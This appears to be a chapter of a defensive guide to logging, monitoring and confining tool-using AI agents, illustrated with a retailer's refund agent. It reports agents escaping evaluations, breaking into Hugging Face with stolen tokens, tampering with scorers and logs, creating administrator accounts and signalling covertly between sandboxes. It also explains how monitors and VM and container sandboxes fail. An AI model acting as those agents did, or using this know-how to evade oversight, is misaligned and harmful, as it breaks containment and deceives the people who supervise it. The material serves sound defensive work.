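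Deleting personal data could break a hash chain. *aiAuthZ* avoids this by encrypting the sensitive contents and storing them separately from the fingerprints in the chain. When the retention period ends, it erases the contents but keeps the rest of the entry, so the chain still passes its checks. If the erased data was guessable, such as a phone number, someone could still test guesses against an ordinary fingerprint. A keyed fingerprint prevents this if the retailer later destroys the key.

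The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep the logs of high-risk AI systems for at least six months, which is short for an investigation. Anthropic found its January incident in August. A company that deleted everything after six months would by then have had no January transcripts to search.

Logging every tool call takes little storage. If each call produces a kilobyte of log, the refund agent fills about 1.5 gigabytes a year. Saving the model's entire context with each call, at perhaps 80 kilobytes a call, would take about 117 gigabytes a year and repeatedly copy customers' messages into the log. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests full records for high-risk actions and summaries for the rest.

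### Draft standards for agent logs

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to allow automatic recording of events. It applies from December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. A refund agent may not count as high-risk. Zhao notes that the article doesn't specify which records would settle a given claim about an agent.

The technical standards are still drafts. In September 2026, an international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, was at the final-draft stage, and a European one, prEN 18229-1, was awaiting approval. AIMS requires tamper-evident audit records, but these wouldn't reveal an action that the agent's software never logged. The latest revision of the Agent Audit Trail draft comes closer to dealing with that problem by adding signed statements that a log is complete, though a signature shows only who made the statement.

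Zhao wants future standards to require a named second writer for every type of consequential action, and regular reconciliation of the two records. The retailer's payment company is already the second writer for refunds, but for customer lookups the retailer would have to rely on the database's own log.

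## What monitoring can and cannot detect

A good log helps during an attack only if somebody notices the right entries in time. The refund agent makes about 4,000 tool calls a day, so a company with fifty agents like it would log 200,000 a day. Nobody can read them all, so software has to pick out the few that a person should review. Security teams have five main methods for this.

| Method | What it examines | What it produces | What it tends to miss |
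|---|---|---|---|
| Known-pattern rules | Single log entries or short sequences | An alarm that names the pattern | Anything nobody has written a rule for |
| Departure from a baseline | An account's activity, compared with its past | A score for how unusual the activity is | Misuse that resembles normal work |
| Correlation | Weak signals from several systems | One alarm that links them | Attacks that leave a single signal, or signals with nothing to connect them |
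| Decoys | Any use of a fake credential or record | An alarm that is rarely false | Anyone who never touches the decoy |
| Review by another model | The agent's actions, and sometimes its written reasoning | A judgement with an explanation | Harmful actions with a plausible justification |

### Rules for known patterns

A known-pattern rule raises an alarm when activity meets a fixed condition, such as one machine trying more than 100 points on the network in a minute. This kind of rule is easy to run and explain, and it could catch a port sweep like the one on OpenAI's network in June.

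AI agents make such rules noisier, because a coding agent doing honest work also starts programs, downloads packages and reads settings files. Staff who tire of the alarms may exempt the agent and everything it starts. The security company Elastic advises against this in a guide that matches the stages of the Hugging Face intrusion to its own detection rules. It recommends tuning out repetitive events, such as package installations on machines that build software, but keeping alarms on four outcomes even when an approved agent is responsible:

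- a service that processes outside data starts a command shell or a download tool
- a program collects credentials
- someone uses those credentials in an unusual way, for example to find out what else they open
- a newly created program, or one connected with an AI tool, contacts an unfamiliar address

An agent can write a new script for every attempt, so a rule that matches one script soon stops being useful, though the outcomes of those attempts change much less. Elastic's guide shows that rules exist for several stages of the intrusion, but it isn't evidence that they would have caught the agents in time. Elastic sells the rules, matched them to the intrusion after reading public accounts of it, and doesn't claim to cover every variant.

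The refund agent can't start programs, so most of these rules don't apply to it. Its refused requests are more informative. One request for another customer's order may be a customer's typo, but ten in an hour from ten different tickets suggest that somebody is testing the agent. The policy check in front of the refund service already refuses these requests, so counting them takes little extra work.

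### Departures from a baseline

Baseline detection measures how far an account's current activity departs from what it normally does, so nobody has to anticipate the attack. Some of Elastic's rules, for example, raise an alarm the first time a long-lived cloud key is used from a new address, or when several addresses use the same token. Such a rule suits the refund agent, which always runs on the same few servers. It would expose an intruder who used the agent's token from somewhere else, but not a customer whose message misleads the agent, because those requests still come from the usual servers.

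Some quantities make better baselines than others. An intruder who used up the key service's allowance would triple the number of records the agent opens in a day, but that number might also rise steeply in the week after Christmas. The number of records per ticket stays near one even in busy weeks, so a rise to three is a clearer sign of an intruder.

A baseline can also include misuse that was already under way. OpenAI says the first file that an agent is known to have written to its package server dates from 20 April. By June agents had been leaving files there for weeks, and a baseline calculated then would have counted the practice as normal. A new agent has no past activity from which to calculate a baseline. A new version of the model may work through a ticket in a different order, so the retailer has to recalculate the baseline after each change.

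### How Hugging Face detected the agents

Correlation combines signals that are too weak to act on separately. A machine that reads its own settings is unremarkable, and so is one that contacts a new outside address. If the same machine does both within a few minutes, and its credential then appears in another part of the network, somebody should investigate.

Hugging Face says it found the July intrusion by correlating signals from its telemetry, the records that machines send about their own activity. Its detection system uses a language model to separate real signals from what the company calls "the daily noise". Its disclosure doesn't list the signals that exposed the compromise.

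The alarm limited the intrusion but came too late to prevent it. The agents entered production on a Saturday and moved between clusters over the weekend before Hugging Face cut them off on Monday. The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day, which suggests that weekends had been a weak point.

Hugging Face also used language models to speed up the investigation, running analysis agents over the recorded actions and finishing in hours what would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the work because the logs were full of attack commands and the safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, and ran it on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the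 company. A retailer that plans to use a rented model in an emergency should check beforehand that it will process logs containing attack commands.

An intruder may be able to manipulate a model that sorts alarms, because the model reads text the intruder can influence, such as file names. The retailer should therefore let the model raise alarms but not cancel those from fixed rules.

### Why most alarms are false

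Every detector flags some harmless events, and the share of harmless events it flags is its false positive rate. Suppose that 20 of the 200,000 daily calls are malicious, and that a detector flags 90% of malicious calls and 0.1% of harmless ones. It would flag about 18 malicious calls and 200 harmless ones a day, so most of its alerts would be false alarms.

Let M mean that a call is malicious, and A that the detector raises an alarm. The chance that an alarm is real is the probability of M and A together, divided by the probability of A. Since an alarm can come from either a malicious call or a harmless one, the probability of A is the sum of those two cases. This gives Bayes' rule:

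P(M | A) = P(A | M) × P(M) / [P(A | M) × P(M) + P(A | not M) × P(not M)]

P(M) is the base rate, the share of all calls that are malicious. Here it is 20 / 200,000, or 0.0001, so

P(M | A) = (0.9 × 0.0001) / (0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.001 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.083

The detector flags 18 of the 20 malicious calls and about 200 of the 199,980 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its alarms are real.

Stefan Axelsson applied this argument to intrusion detection in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and Its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) and concluded that a detector's usefulness is limited more by its false positive rate than by its ability to recognise attacks. In the same example, catching all 20 malicious calls would raise the share of real alarms only from 8% to 9%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise it to 47%. If attackers made only two malicious calls a day, fewer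 than 1% of the original detector's alarms would be real.

Checking 218 alarms at three minutes each takes nearly 11 hours. *AI Agents Breached an Enterprise Network in 10 Hours* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports on an intrusion that took less time than that. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that AI agents had helped the attacker do weeks of work in a single day. One person checking the alarms in order might reach the important one after the intruder had finished.

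### Grouping calls into sessions

Grouping related calls into sessions gives a detector fewer things to judge. Fifty refund agents handle 20,000 tickets a day, with about ten calls per ticket. If the 20 malicious calls belong to four tickets, a detector that judges whole tickets with the same accuracy as before would raise about 24 alarms a day, and 15% of them would be real.

Requiring two flagged calls on the same ticket works much better. Ten calls form 45 pairs, so the chance that a harmless ticket has at least two of its ten calls flagged by accident is about 45 × 0.001², or 0.000045. Over 20,000 tickets, that comes to about 0.9 false alarms a day. A ticket with five malicious calls, each with a 90% chance of being flagged, almost always has at least two flagged. The retailer would get about five alarms a day, four of them real.

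This result depends on false flags being independent of one another, and often they won't be, because a strange but honest complaint may lead the agent to make several unusual calls. If false flags always came in pairs on the same ticket, there would be 100 false alarms a day, and only 4% of all alarms would be real. The retailer can check its own logs to see how often false flags occur on the same ticket.

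Grouping can also hide a single serious action. A refund takes only one call, so the retailer should keep separate alarms for any action that could do serious damage by itself.

### Planting decoys

A decoy credential looks genuine but opens nothing, and no legitimate task uses it. The retailer could put one in the settings on the agent's server. It could also add a few fictional customers to its database and raise an alarm whenever somebody looks them up.

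Decoys miss most misuse but produce very few false alarms. Suppose they catch only 2 of the 20 malicious calls each day, and one harmless event a week triggers a decoy, such as a curious employee opening a fictional record. In a week, 14 of the 15 alarms would be real.

| Method | Real alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge each call | 18 of 20 calls | 200 | 8% |
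| Judge each ticket once | 3.6 of 4 tickets | 20 | 15% |
| Require two flagged calls on a ticket | 4 of 4 tickets | 0.9 | 82% |
| Plant decoys | 2 of 20 calls | 0.14 | 93% |

The rates in the table are assumptions, but the contrast shows why a detector that misses nine attacks in ten can still be worth having. It takes almost no staff time, and staff have good reason to take each alarm seriously.

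Decoys work best against intruders who explore. GTG-1002's agents tried the credentials they had collected on one system after another, which is how an intruder would set off a decoy. Decoys can also catch an agent that oversteps its task. If the token PocketOS's coding agent found had been a decoy, using it would have raised an alarm without destroying anything. Decoys do little against an agent that misuses only the access its job requires.

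OpenAI is adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research network, though its report gives no results for them. It is also adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work. The retailer could run a similar test with little effort by using a decoy itself once a month and checking that the alarm reaches someone.

### Review by another model

A reviewing model can assess things that no fixed rule describes, such as whether a refund makes sense given the complaint. OpenAI uses two kinds. An action reviewer called auto-review checks tool calls that need elevated permissions before they run, and either blocks a risky call or asks the user to confirm it. A reasoning monitor checks the agent's actions and the text it writes while working for signs of deception, data theft or attempts to get around safeguards.

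Neither the reasoning monitor nor the action reviewer was running on the July evaluations. OpenAI later tested both on records of the incident. It says the reasoning monitor it now uses would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It also says that, in preliminary experiments, the action reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

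The claim about the reasoning monitor is plausible, partly because the agents often wrote openly about what they were doing. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) quotes one that described attacking Hugging Face with a leaked token and added, "This is arguably unauthorized." Some agents tried to tamper with their outputs or message logs, but they discussed this openly in their reasoning too. OpenAI found that almost all the attempts it saw were aimed at the automated scorer, and that none had affected the logs its monitors read. These agents were therefore easier for the monitor to detect than an agent that kept its intentions out of its written reasoning would be.

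A monitor could also have missed the first two days of the agents' activity and still given more than a day's warning. Agents reached the internet just after midnight on 8 July and first obtained secrets from Hugging Face early on 11 July.

A bigger problem is that OpenAI may have tuned the monitor with hindsight. For its review of past runs, it improved its monitoring specifically to catch the behaviour seen in the incident, and it doesn't say how much of that improvement is in the monitor on which it bases its claim. A detector adjusted to one case should find that case, so a fairer test would use incidents the developers had not seen, mixed with many ordinary runs.

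Measuring false positives also requires ordinary runs, and OpenAI does not report a false positive rate. It has reviewed millions of runs, and a rate of 0.1% would produce 1,000 false alarms per million. Staff also have to act on correct alarms, and in June they received one and let the test continue. OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity behind its most severe alerts unless they can quickly show that an alert is false.

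The claim about the action reviewer is weaker, because a reviewer that catches "most" dangerous actions still misses some, and a persistent agent can keep trying until one gets through. If a reviewer flags 90% of dangerous actions, an agent attempts 20, and the results are independent, the reviewer has about a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of flagging all 20 and an almost 100% chance of flagging at least one. Such a reviewer is therefore much more useful for detecting a persistent agent than for blocking every dangerous action, provided that somebody responds to the first flag.

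Tests by Sharma and colleagues provide some independent evidence about this kind of reviewer. Claude Code's Auto mode, which works similarly, would have permitted 13% of the attacks in those tests. That is reasonably consistent with a claim that a reviewer catches most dangerous actions, though the attacks were of a different kind.

Models used to review transcripts can also judge them too leniently. METR and Redwood's inquiry into the July incident relied mainly on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although it was one of the models involved in the incident. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private code, with a description that made the change look harmless. The model analysing the transcript did not make clear that this was deceptive. The inquiry found no sign that the omission was deliberate. Even so, a company that uses one model to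 check another should have people read a sample of the transcripts that the reviewing model passed.

OpenAI's strongest evidence concerns which activities its monitors covered. Before July, its reasoning monitors covered most of its staff's use of coding agents and many training runs. OpenAI had not switched them on for the evaluations in which the agents escaped, so more accurate monitors would have made no difference in July. It now requires reasoning monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations.

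### Traces of agent-run intrusions

Unit 42 has also studied the traces intruders' agents leave behind. In *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*, published in November, Dekel and Fakterman (2026) described campaigns in which attackers used agents to automate intrusions across several kinds of system. Faisal (2026) reports in *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* that the study covers more than ten campaigns between July and September, against targets including governments, manufacturers and schools. In each campaign, a person chose the goal and provided the first access, and an agent did most of the work inside.

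The agents left traces in their scripts and in the timing of their commands. The scripts had section headings and unusually detailed comments, and in more than half the campaigns they also contained notes explaining what the agent was doing and why. The median gap between commands was 1.4 seconds when an agent was in control and 23.9 seconds when a person was.

Speed is most useful for detecting intruders on accounts that belong to people, since no employee types a command every 1.4 seconds. It is less useful for the refund agent, which may make ten quick calls on one ticket and then wait for the next, so the retailer would have to look at longer periods. The agent averages 167 calls an hour, whereas an intruder who kept up a call every 1.4 seconds would make about 2,570. But real campaigns include long pauses. One ran about 800 different commands in 140 minutes of activity, or roughly 340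 an hour. Another ran more than 8,000 over 12 days, or under 30 an hour on average. The retailer should therefore measure short bursts as well as hourly and daily totals.

Elastic lists similar signs from the Hugging Face intrusion. The agents repeated actions that had already succeeded, issued malformed commands after skilful steps, and searched for terms connected with their test. Elastic recommends using such signs to help interpret other alarms, not as grounds for blocking an account. That seems right, because an honest agent that has lost track of its work also repeats itself.

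These traces may disappear as agents and their tools change. The study can't show how common they are, because Unit 42 would have found it harder to recognise an agent's work if the scripts looked ordinary. The scripts also don't reliably identify the attacker. Agents write new ones for each target, so investigators have no stable pattern to connect with a particular group.

### Whether defenders noticed

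Whether defenders notice agents in practice is a harder question than whether a detector can recognise them. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) describes experiments in which a defending agent faces an attacking one on a simulated network. The defending agent regularly checks logs and traffic for signs of an attack, such as failed logins and port scans. A language model then chooses a response, such as replacing credentials, isolating a machine or setting up a decoy.

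The defending agent has administrator credentials, full access to the monitoring tools and documents describing the network. On one platform it also starts 30 minutes before the attacker. Real defenders know their own networks better than an intruder does, but they seldom know that an attack is about to begin. Success under these conditions would overstate how well the retailer's staff would do on an ordinary night.

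The defenders in the 2026 incidents had no such warning. Hugging Face noticed the agents within about two days of their entering production, but two of the organisations that Anthropic's models broke into had noticed nothing before Anthropic contacted them.

Even this small sample probably makes defenders look better at detection than they are, because it can't include intrusions that nobody noticed. Some cases are discovered by luck. Unit 42 could study one agent-run campaign in detail because the agent had accidentally made its working files public, including its session logs and configuration.

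### Which kinds of misuse are visible

| Visibility | Examples | Most useful methods |
|---|---|---|
| Usually visible | Scanning the network, creating an administrator account, using a decoy | Known-pattern rules and decoys |
| Sometimes visible | Unusual volume, or permitted actions in an unusual sequence | Baselines, correlation and review by another model |
| Nearly invisible | Small, permitted and plausible actions | Totals over several weeks, and evidence from outside the log |

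Misuse in the first row leaves a distinctive trace, but somebody has to look for it. Normal work on a package server rarely requires a new administrator, so an alarm for each new administrator account would produce few false positives. Yet agents had created 22 administrator accounts before OpenAI's responders removed them in the first hours of 20 July. The responders also disabled 311 sections of the package server that agents had used for messages.

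In the second row, the same activity can be legitimate or malicious. If the maintenance agent changes the payroll software minutes after reading a ticket about a website fault, each step is permitted but the sequence is odd. It might be an attack, or the two systems might share a faulty component. A detector can flag the sequence, but the reviewer needs to know the systems well enough to tell the difference.

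The false claim for a cracked kettle belongs in the last row, because its log entry looks the same as an honest one.

Many false claims together may still show up in the totals. The refund agent normally pays 100 refunds on 400 tickets a day. If each ticket independently has a 25% chance of ending in a refund, the daily total has a standard deviation of about 9, so ten extra refunds in a day would not stand out. Over 30 days, ten extra refunds a day add up to 300, more than six times the 30-day standard deviation of about 47. Chance alone would almost never produce such a difference, but a bad batch of kettles could.

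By then the retailer would have paid $12,000 on the false claims, and the totals would not show which customers had lied. The extra $400 a day would have stayed within the $4,000 daily limit on automatic refunds. That limit caps the daily loss even if nobody notices the fraud.

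## Confining the agent before anything goes wrong

Confinement applies the idea behind the daily refund limit to the agent's surroundings. It limits what a compromised agent can affect, regardless of what the agent intends or whether anyone is watching. Six kinds of control provide most of this protection.

| Layer | What it separates | What it shares with its surroundings | What a failure exposes |
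|---|---|---|---|
| Process isolation | One program's memory from another's | The operating system, and often files and a user account | Other programs on the machine |
| Container | A program's view of files, programs and the network from the host's | The host's kernel | The host and its other containers |
| Small virtual machine | A whole operating system from its host | The processor, and the software that imitates hardware | The host and its other virtual machines |
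| Network segmentation | One group of machines from another | Permitted connections, and common services such as login | Neighbouring groups of machines |
| Egress control | Internal machines from most outside destinations | Approved destinations, and services with their own internet access | A way to send data out and bring tools in |
| Rate limit | Nothing, but it slows permitted actions | Everything | The same actions at full speed |

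The refund agent calls only a few fixed tools, so the last three layers matter most for it. The retailer's maintenance agent installs and runs software, so it also needs strong isolation on its own machine.

### Containers and virtual machines

The kernel is the core of an operating system and controls every program's access to memory, files and the network. Containers on one machine share its kernel, so, as Podala Narasimha notes, a single kernel flaw is enough to let an agent escape. A product called gVisor reduces this risk by placing a second kernel, which runs as an ordinary program, between the container and the host. A virtual machine imitates a whole computer and runs its own kernel. Small virtual machines, such as those made with Firecracker, omit most of the imitated devices, so there is less code to attack.

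Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, tested whether an agent with a command line inside a container could reach a secret hidden outside it. They planted weaknesses such as careless configuration, excessive privileges and kernel flaws. Claude Mythos Preview did so well that the test can no longer distinguish stronger models.

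That result covers only containers with a planted weakness. Help Net Security's *AI agents escape significantly less once you close the door* (2026), an article sponsored by the security company Escape, reports that agents got out of misconfigured containers but never out of hardened ones, with or without gVisor. Careful configuration seems to help a great deal, though this evidence comes from a vendor.

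Virtual machines have failed against a more capable attacker. Dinaburg (2026), in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, asked GPT-5.6-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, to break out of the kind of virtual machine Dinaburg normally used as a sandbox. Dinaburg counts three escapes:

1. The agent built an attack on a recently disclosed flaw in the host's kernel. The attack froze the host about an hour after the start, so this was closer to a near miss than an escape.
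2. After Dinaburg updated the kernel, the agent combined two flaws in the software that gives the virtual machine its network connection. The developers had fixed both, but the fixes had not reached Dinaburg's version of Linux.
3. After Dinaburg rebuilt the virtual machine software from the latest source code, the agent worked for about 12 hours and escaped using three previously unknown flaws and one that was already fixed elsewhere.

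This was one test on one developer's computer, which ran an older Linux release with some processor protections switched off. It still shows that installing updates promptly is necessary but may not be enough. The agent also found a vulnerable printing service on the host, but a separate control limiting what that service could do blocked the attack. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) reports that Firecracker provided some containment but still had vulnerabilities.

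Even an intact virtual machine shares a processor with other virtual machines on the same host. According to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Agents Demonstrate VM Escapes and Secret Cross-Sandbox Communication* (2026), OpenAI asked agents in separate small virtual machines to exchange made-up secrets without a network or shared files. The agents succeeded by using tiny differences in how fast the processor returned data, which is a covert channel in Lampson's sense. Running sensitive agents on separate physical machines would remove that channel but cost more.

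An agent can also affect the host without leaving its sandbox. *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran* (Miner, 2026) describes research by Pillar Security in which the sandbox worked as designed, but a coding agent wrote a file to a shared folder and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran it. *Top AI coding agents can be easy victims to sandbox escapes* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the problem affected leading coding agents.

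### Dividing the network

Segmentation divides a network into groups of machines and permits only listed connections between them. Micro-segmentation sets such rules for individual programs. If the retailer has 60 servers and each can contact the other 59, there are 3,540 possible connections. If the retailer divides the servers into five groups of 12 and permits connections only within a group, 660 remain, a reduction of 81%. It then has to add back the few connections between groups that the business needs, such as the refund agent's connection to the refund service.

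Published estimates of the benefit are based on similar calculations. In *Towards a Zero-Trust Micro-segmentation Network Security Strategy*, Basta, Ikram and colleagues (2021) compared graphs of a network before and after micro-segmentation. Measures of exposure, and of resistance to an attacker with a particular goal, improved by 60% to 90%. They noted that there were almost no published assessments of the technique's impact.

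*How segmented is my network?* (2026) summarises later and related work. One set of metrics estimates how far an attacker could spread in a given number of steps, and another study found that lateral movement was less successful when firewalls stood between zones. This work supports the view that segmentation slows intruders, but none of it compares real intrusions at companies with and without segmentation, so the percentages don't predict how many breaches a retailer would avoid.

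Counting connections also treats them all alike. An intruder needs only one route to payroll, and the route through the ticket queue and the maintenance agent uses connections the retailer has deliberately permitted.

### Why a blocked connection is not isolation

Egress control applies the same rule to outbound connections. Podala Narasimha recommends blocking all outside destinations by default and permitting a few by domain name, because the IP addresses behind those names change. The refund agent's server needs to reach its tool gateway, the service that looks up domain names, and the rented model. Data can still leave through the model, because the agent sends everything in its context to the AI company.

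The filter can have flaws too. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the security startup AIR found one in Vercel Sandbox, a widely used commercial product. The flaw could have let an agent send data to destinations outside the approved list.

A more common mistake is to check only the agent's own connection. OpenAI's test agents got out in July 2026 through a package server that had its own connection. In late September, according to The Hacker News, an agent in training also reached an outside chatbot through a misconfigured name-lookup service, and OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models. OpenAI's red team, a group authorised to attack the company's systems, later found more routes through services for metrics, logging and authentication.

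Any service an agent can contact is therefore part of the boundary. Raftari makes this point about package servers and caches, and it also applies to proxies and shared storage. For each service, the retailer should ask what the service can contact that the agent can't, and whether the agent can leave anything there for another program to read or run.

| Service | What it could give a compromised agent | A safer arrangement |
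|---|---|---|
| Package server | A connection to the internet | Load approved packages in advance and remove the server's outside connection |
| Cache | A way to replace files that other programs trust | Give each agent its own cache |
| Proxy | Access to any site the proxy can reach | Permit only the destinations that the task needs |
| Shared storage | Messages to other agents, or files that a trusted program runs | Use a separate folder for each task, and never run its contents outside the sandbox |
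| Email service | A message to anyone | Send only to the customer on the ticket |

According to OpenAI's technical report, from 9 July an agent made the package server cache the agent's own software under the name of a trusted program. Any test machine that requested that program could then have received the substitute, but OpenAI found no evidence that this happened.

The limits should also be enforced outside the agent's machine. The two agents that took over the virtual machines around their sandboxes in July could presumably have removed any firewall on those machines. OpenAI's outbound controls ran elsewhere and still blocked a direct connection. Raftari adds that logs and stop controls need identities and infrastructure that the agent can't access.

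### Limits on speed and quantity

The key service already caps how many customer records the refund agent can open. Podala Narasimha also recommends limits on tool calls, changes, model use and spending. The refund agent averages 167 tool calls an hour and about ten per ticket, so the retailer might allow 500 an hour and 30 per ticket. The hourly limit would block about four fifths of the calls from an intruder working at the pace Unit 42 measured.

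A circuit breaker goes further and pauses the agent after a warning sign, such as repeated refusals or a repair that keeps failing. In one of Podala Narasimha's examples, an agent that nobody has attacked makes an outage worse by repeatedly restarting a service when the fault is in a database elsewhere. Podala Narasimha considers such loops the most likely harm in practice, and a cap on changes to any one system stops them without anyone having to diagnose the cause.

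Strangers could trigger automatic pauses on purpose, just as they could use up the key service's allowance. So the retailer could pause individual tickets first and stop the whole agent only for more serious warning signs.

A limit should also raise an alarm when an agent reaches it. The July outage led OpenAI's responders to the agents on the package server. A limit without an alarm might have prevented the outage and left the agents undetected. A rate limit would not have saved PocketOS, whose agent deleted the database with a single request.

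### The arithmetic of layers

Since every layer can fail, the usual answer is to use several. Suppose three controls each have a 10% chance of containing a flaw that a particular attacker can exploit. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all three fail is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

Now add a 5% chance of one shared cause that defeats all three, such as a stolen administrator's password that works on each of them. In the other 95% of cases, the controls still fail together 0.1% of the time:

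0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051, or 5.1%.

The shared cause makes complete failure about 51 times as likely. Halving the chance of the shared cause would reduce the chance of complete failure to 2.6%, while adding a fourth control that the same password opens would only reduce it to 5.0%.

The retailer should vary the identities, software and administrators between layers. One kernel flaw could defeat process isolation, a container and a firewall if all three run on the same machine. A small virtual machine, a firewall run by the network team and a payment limit inside the refund service have much less in common, so they are less likely to fail together. OpenAI's agents showed the danger of overlap in July, when they read the monitoring tool's credentials in the system it was supposed to watch.

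A more skilled attacker is also more likely to defeat every control. If better models raised each control's chance of failure from 10% to 50%, the chance of three otherwise independent controls all failing would rise from 0.1% to 12.5%. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Ajeya Cotra of METR says that focusing only on securing test environments is a "losing battle" because agents will be much more capable in six months.

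Cotra's argument is persuasive for companies developing the most capable models, and it is a reason to reduce agents' attempts to escape as well as block them. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports some progress. In tests with decoy targets, GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards tried to access them 56% of the time, while the newer Astra never did. But the retailer still needs the layers, because decoy tests can't show how a model will behave in every real environment and the refund agent also faces strangers who want it to misbehave.

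### OpenAI's research network after July

OpenAI rebuilt its research network on the assumption that any one part might be compromised. On 20 July it required all workloads on the affected research platform to run in small virtual machines, initially blocked all their outbound connections, and cut off their access to the package server. It later removed that server from the platform.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets the standard that compromising one workload or supporting service must not, by itself, give access to the internet or other internal networks. The company's longer-term design has two separate layers of network isolation for high-risk workloads, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster. These workloads may not reach the internet directly or through another service, though some may use a store of saved web content.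 Other controls are meant to prevent workloads and compromised services from changing their own network boundaries.

OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August, saying that the new security requirements were in place. The name-lookup failure came about a month later. It gave only limited internet access, but it involved another overlooked service, the kind of weakness the redesign was meant to remove.

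OpenAI then used large amounts of computing power to attack its own environment. Some tests assumed that the agent had already taken over a host machine, which is a good way to test the remaining layers of defense. The attacking agents found ways out of virtual machines and through firewalls, as well as previously unknown flaws in widely used software. The company strengthened its controls, resumed training on 1 October, and now trains its most advanced models without live internet access.

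OpenAI has tested the new network hard, but it ran the tests itself. The tests found serious vulnerabilities, which is better evidence that the testing was good than that the network is secure. A list of repaired vulnerabilities doesn't show how many remain.

### A reference design for Kubernetes

Most companies can't rebuild their networks on that scale. Podala Narasimha's design, published in October, uses existing tools for Kubernetes, a common system for running containers across many machines. The agent has no direct connection to the Kubernetes control interface, so all its requests go through a gateway. Code the agent writes runs in a temporary sandbox with a separate kernel, no credentials and normally no outside connection.

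The control interface then repeats some of the gateway's checks. For example, an attacker might plant an instruction in a log to shut down every copy of the checkout service. One agent reads the logs and passes a summary to a second agent, which plans changes. If the second agent still proposes the shutdown, the gateway refuses it, or the control interface does if the gateway is misconfigured. The duplication is deliberate, because the gateway has more information about the task but the control interface is harder to bypass.

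Many of the components are established products, but nobody has tested the combination. Podala Narasimha reports no red-team exercise, attack success rates, delays or costs. One proposed experiment is to switch off the upper layers and check whether each lower layer can prevent the harm alone.

One reason to run that experiment is that the paper's sample rule for the control interface covers only accounts in the agents' part of the cluster, while the tool servers that make the changes have accounts in another part. According to the text, the rules should cover both parts, but a company that copied only the sample could have one fewer layer of protection than it thought.

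### Checking that the boundary still holds

OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox before the July incident. But a test can miss flaws, and its results may not hold after somebody changes the network. According to OpenAI's technical report, gaps often come from human error, or from several seemingly unrelated changes over days or weeks.

An automated probe is a small program that regularly tries to do what the boundary should prevent. The retailer could run one beside the refund agent. The probe would try to contact an outside server the retailer owns and raise an alarm if it succeeded. If a faulty change opens the connection at a random moment, an hourly probe will find it after 30 minutes on average, enough time for an agent to issue nearly 1,300 commands at one every 1.4 seconds. A probe every five minutes would cut the average to about 107 commands.

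Raftari recommends verifying connections before and during every test run. At Anthropic and Google, environments described as closed had live connections, which a simple probe could have revealed before the agents started. At OpenAI, the way out was a permitted service, so probes should also check whether each permitted service offers a way out.

Red teams look for escape routes that nobody has thought to probe, and they can use software for part of this work. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes SandboxEval, which checks whether a framework used to test AI models allows data leaks, unauthorised file changes or unwanted network access. An agent used to test confinement by trying to break out must itself be strictly confined. Raftari proposes a test network with fictional services and decoy outside addresses, and no route to any public system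 that the testers don't control.

The third check is an alarm on configuration changes. The retailer keeps an approved copy of its firewall rules and permissions, compares it with the live settings, and investigates any difference. It can also run the probes after every approved change, since approved changes can create security holes too. The alarm should also go to someone who doesn't manage the rules.

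### What confinement costs

Stronger isolation can slow programs down. gVisor delays programs that make many requests to the operating system, and a new sandbox takes time to start, though keeping some ready in advance can reduce the wait to under a second. Segmentation seems to add less delay. *How segmented is my network?* summarises one study in which micro-segmentation added minimal delay and lost no data.

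Broken workflows are usually a bigger problem. Blocking outside connections, for example, stops an agent from looking up software documentation. OpenAI says its new controls caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", including a two-week pause in training the models it planned to release.

The upkeep is also ongoing, as Dinaburg's missing updates showed, and it varies by cloud provider. According to Podala Narasimha, Google and Microsoft offer managed sandboxes for Kubernetes, but Amazon's customers have to install and update their own. Microsoft charges extra for filtering outside connections by domain name, and Amazon's built-in network rules don't support it.

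For the refund agent, these costs are small because it contacts only a few services and never runs new code. The maintenance agent is harder to restrict. Suppose its restrictions take up three hours of an engineer's time a week at $60 an hour, or $9,360 a year, and a serious breach would cost $500,000. The restrictions would pay for themselves if they cut the yearly chance of such a breach by about two percentage points. Nobody has measured whether they do, but the retailer should be most willing to pay for restrictions on an agent that can change the payroll software.

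## Cutting off access and recovering

When confinement fails, the loss depends on how quickly the retailer can end the intruder's access. Staff need time to detect the misuse, decide what to do and revoke the credential, and a token issued earlier may keep working until it expires. If the harm builds up at a steady rate, it is roughly

harm = rate of harm × (time to detect + decide + revoke + expire)

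Suppose an intruder with the refund agent's token reads five customer records a second. The staff notice after 20 minutes, take 30 minutes to decide and 5 to revoke the credential, and the last token issued works for another 60 minutes. In those 115 minutes the intruder reads 34,500 records, about a sixth of the database.

| Change | Total delay | Records exposed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 115 minutes | 34,500 |
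| Detect in 10 minutes instead of 20 | 105 minutes | 31,500 |
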